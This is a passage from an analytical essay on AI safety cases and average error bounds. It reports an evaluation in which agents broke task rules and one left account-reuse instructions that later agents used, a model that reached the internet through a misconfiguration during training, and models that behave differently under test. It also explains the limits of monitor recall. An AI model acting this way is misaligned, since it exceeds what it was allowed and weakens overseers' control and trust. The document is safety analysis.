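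The average also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

The actions were not independent either. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The calculation with Z assumes that this cannot happen. If it does, errors from separate runs can add up.

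The debate safety case requires a datacentre with no outside connection, so the incident does not refute it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment. But the incident does show that runs can stop being separate without that isolation, and other incidents show that isolation can fail. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a way around its restrictions on outside access. In September 2026, according to IT之家, another OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access during training, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

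The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and a security alert drew attention to it on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, so nearly all of the delay k was the time it took to notice the behaviour. AISI is now adding monitoring of each test as it runs.

AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from a small number of events under unusual conditions. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when a permitted solution was available. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that the people they contacted were real. The figures cannot show how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere.

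### What developers claim

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning training run of an advanced model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

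OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment. 卜 describes the procedures around them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for its weaknesses. Each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A newly discovered weakness that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every run it affects.

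These are mostly requirements about procedure. The closest to an error rate is the requirement for monitoring with high *recall*, the share of misaligned actions that the monitor detects. Recall is also an average. A monitor with 99 per cent recall misses 10 out of 1,000 misaligned actions, and the developer still has to show that those 10 could not do unacceptable harm. The requirement also covers only known types of misbehaviour, and high recall on those does not show that the monitor would detect a new type.

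For the worst cases, OpenAI relies on limiting what a model can reach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. In terms of the low-stakes setting, these measures reduce ρ or raise Z, so they complement an average bound.

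Those measures become less effective as a model moves from training into use. Employees give it access to the internet, internal messages and company code, so each action can do more harm. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important at this stage. Developers must then rely more on the model's own behaviour, and the low-stakes premise becomes harder to defend.

Measurements of that behaviour are also limited. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so the company uses proxies. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests overstated the problem, but tests could also understate it. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing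 models. However, a test score is not the error rate that a calculation with Z requires.

Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on AI news, that fully implementing the September guidelines would greatly improve the present situation, but he doubts whether it would be enough.

### Claims and the premises they need

An average bound is well suited to budgeting for recoverable errors. Suppose a coding assistant makes 10,000 changes to a program, and undoing a faulty one takes up to 20 minutes. With a target of 1 per cent and a slack of 11, it makes at most 111 faulty changes, which take at most 37 hours to undo. This claim requires only the theorem's assumptions, including that the developers notice every faulty change and that none takes longer than 20 minutes to undo.

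The bound also supports the claim that the budget stays valid under drift. If the company switches to an unfamiliar programming language, it doesn't need new test cases as long as the same assumptions hold. However, all 111 faults may come in the first week.

Other claims need premises that the bound does not supply.

| Claim | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| No unacceptable outcome will occur in a run | It takes more bad actions than the bound and any burst allow, and acceptable-looking actions cannot add up to it |
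| The next decision is unlikely to do harm | The next case resembles the past cases, for example because they are exchangeable |
| Errors are rare in one particular situation | A separate bound covers that situation, with enough rounds to outweigh its slack |
| The remaining errors are minor | Reviewers can recognize severe errors, and the system does not choose errors that they will miss |
| The system will not cause an irreversible loss | A safety filter with a correct model, or a reliable person who can answer in time, keeps it away from such losses |
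| The system will behave in use as it did in tests | It cannot tell the two apart, or its developers understand how it chooses its actions |

Some of these premises, such as a safety filter that excludes every irreversible loss, would establish the claim without the average bound.
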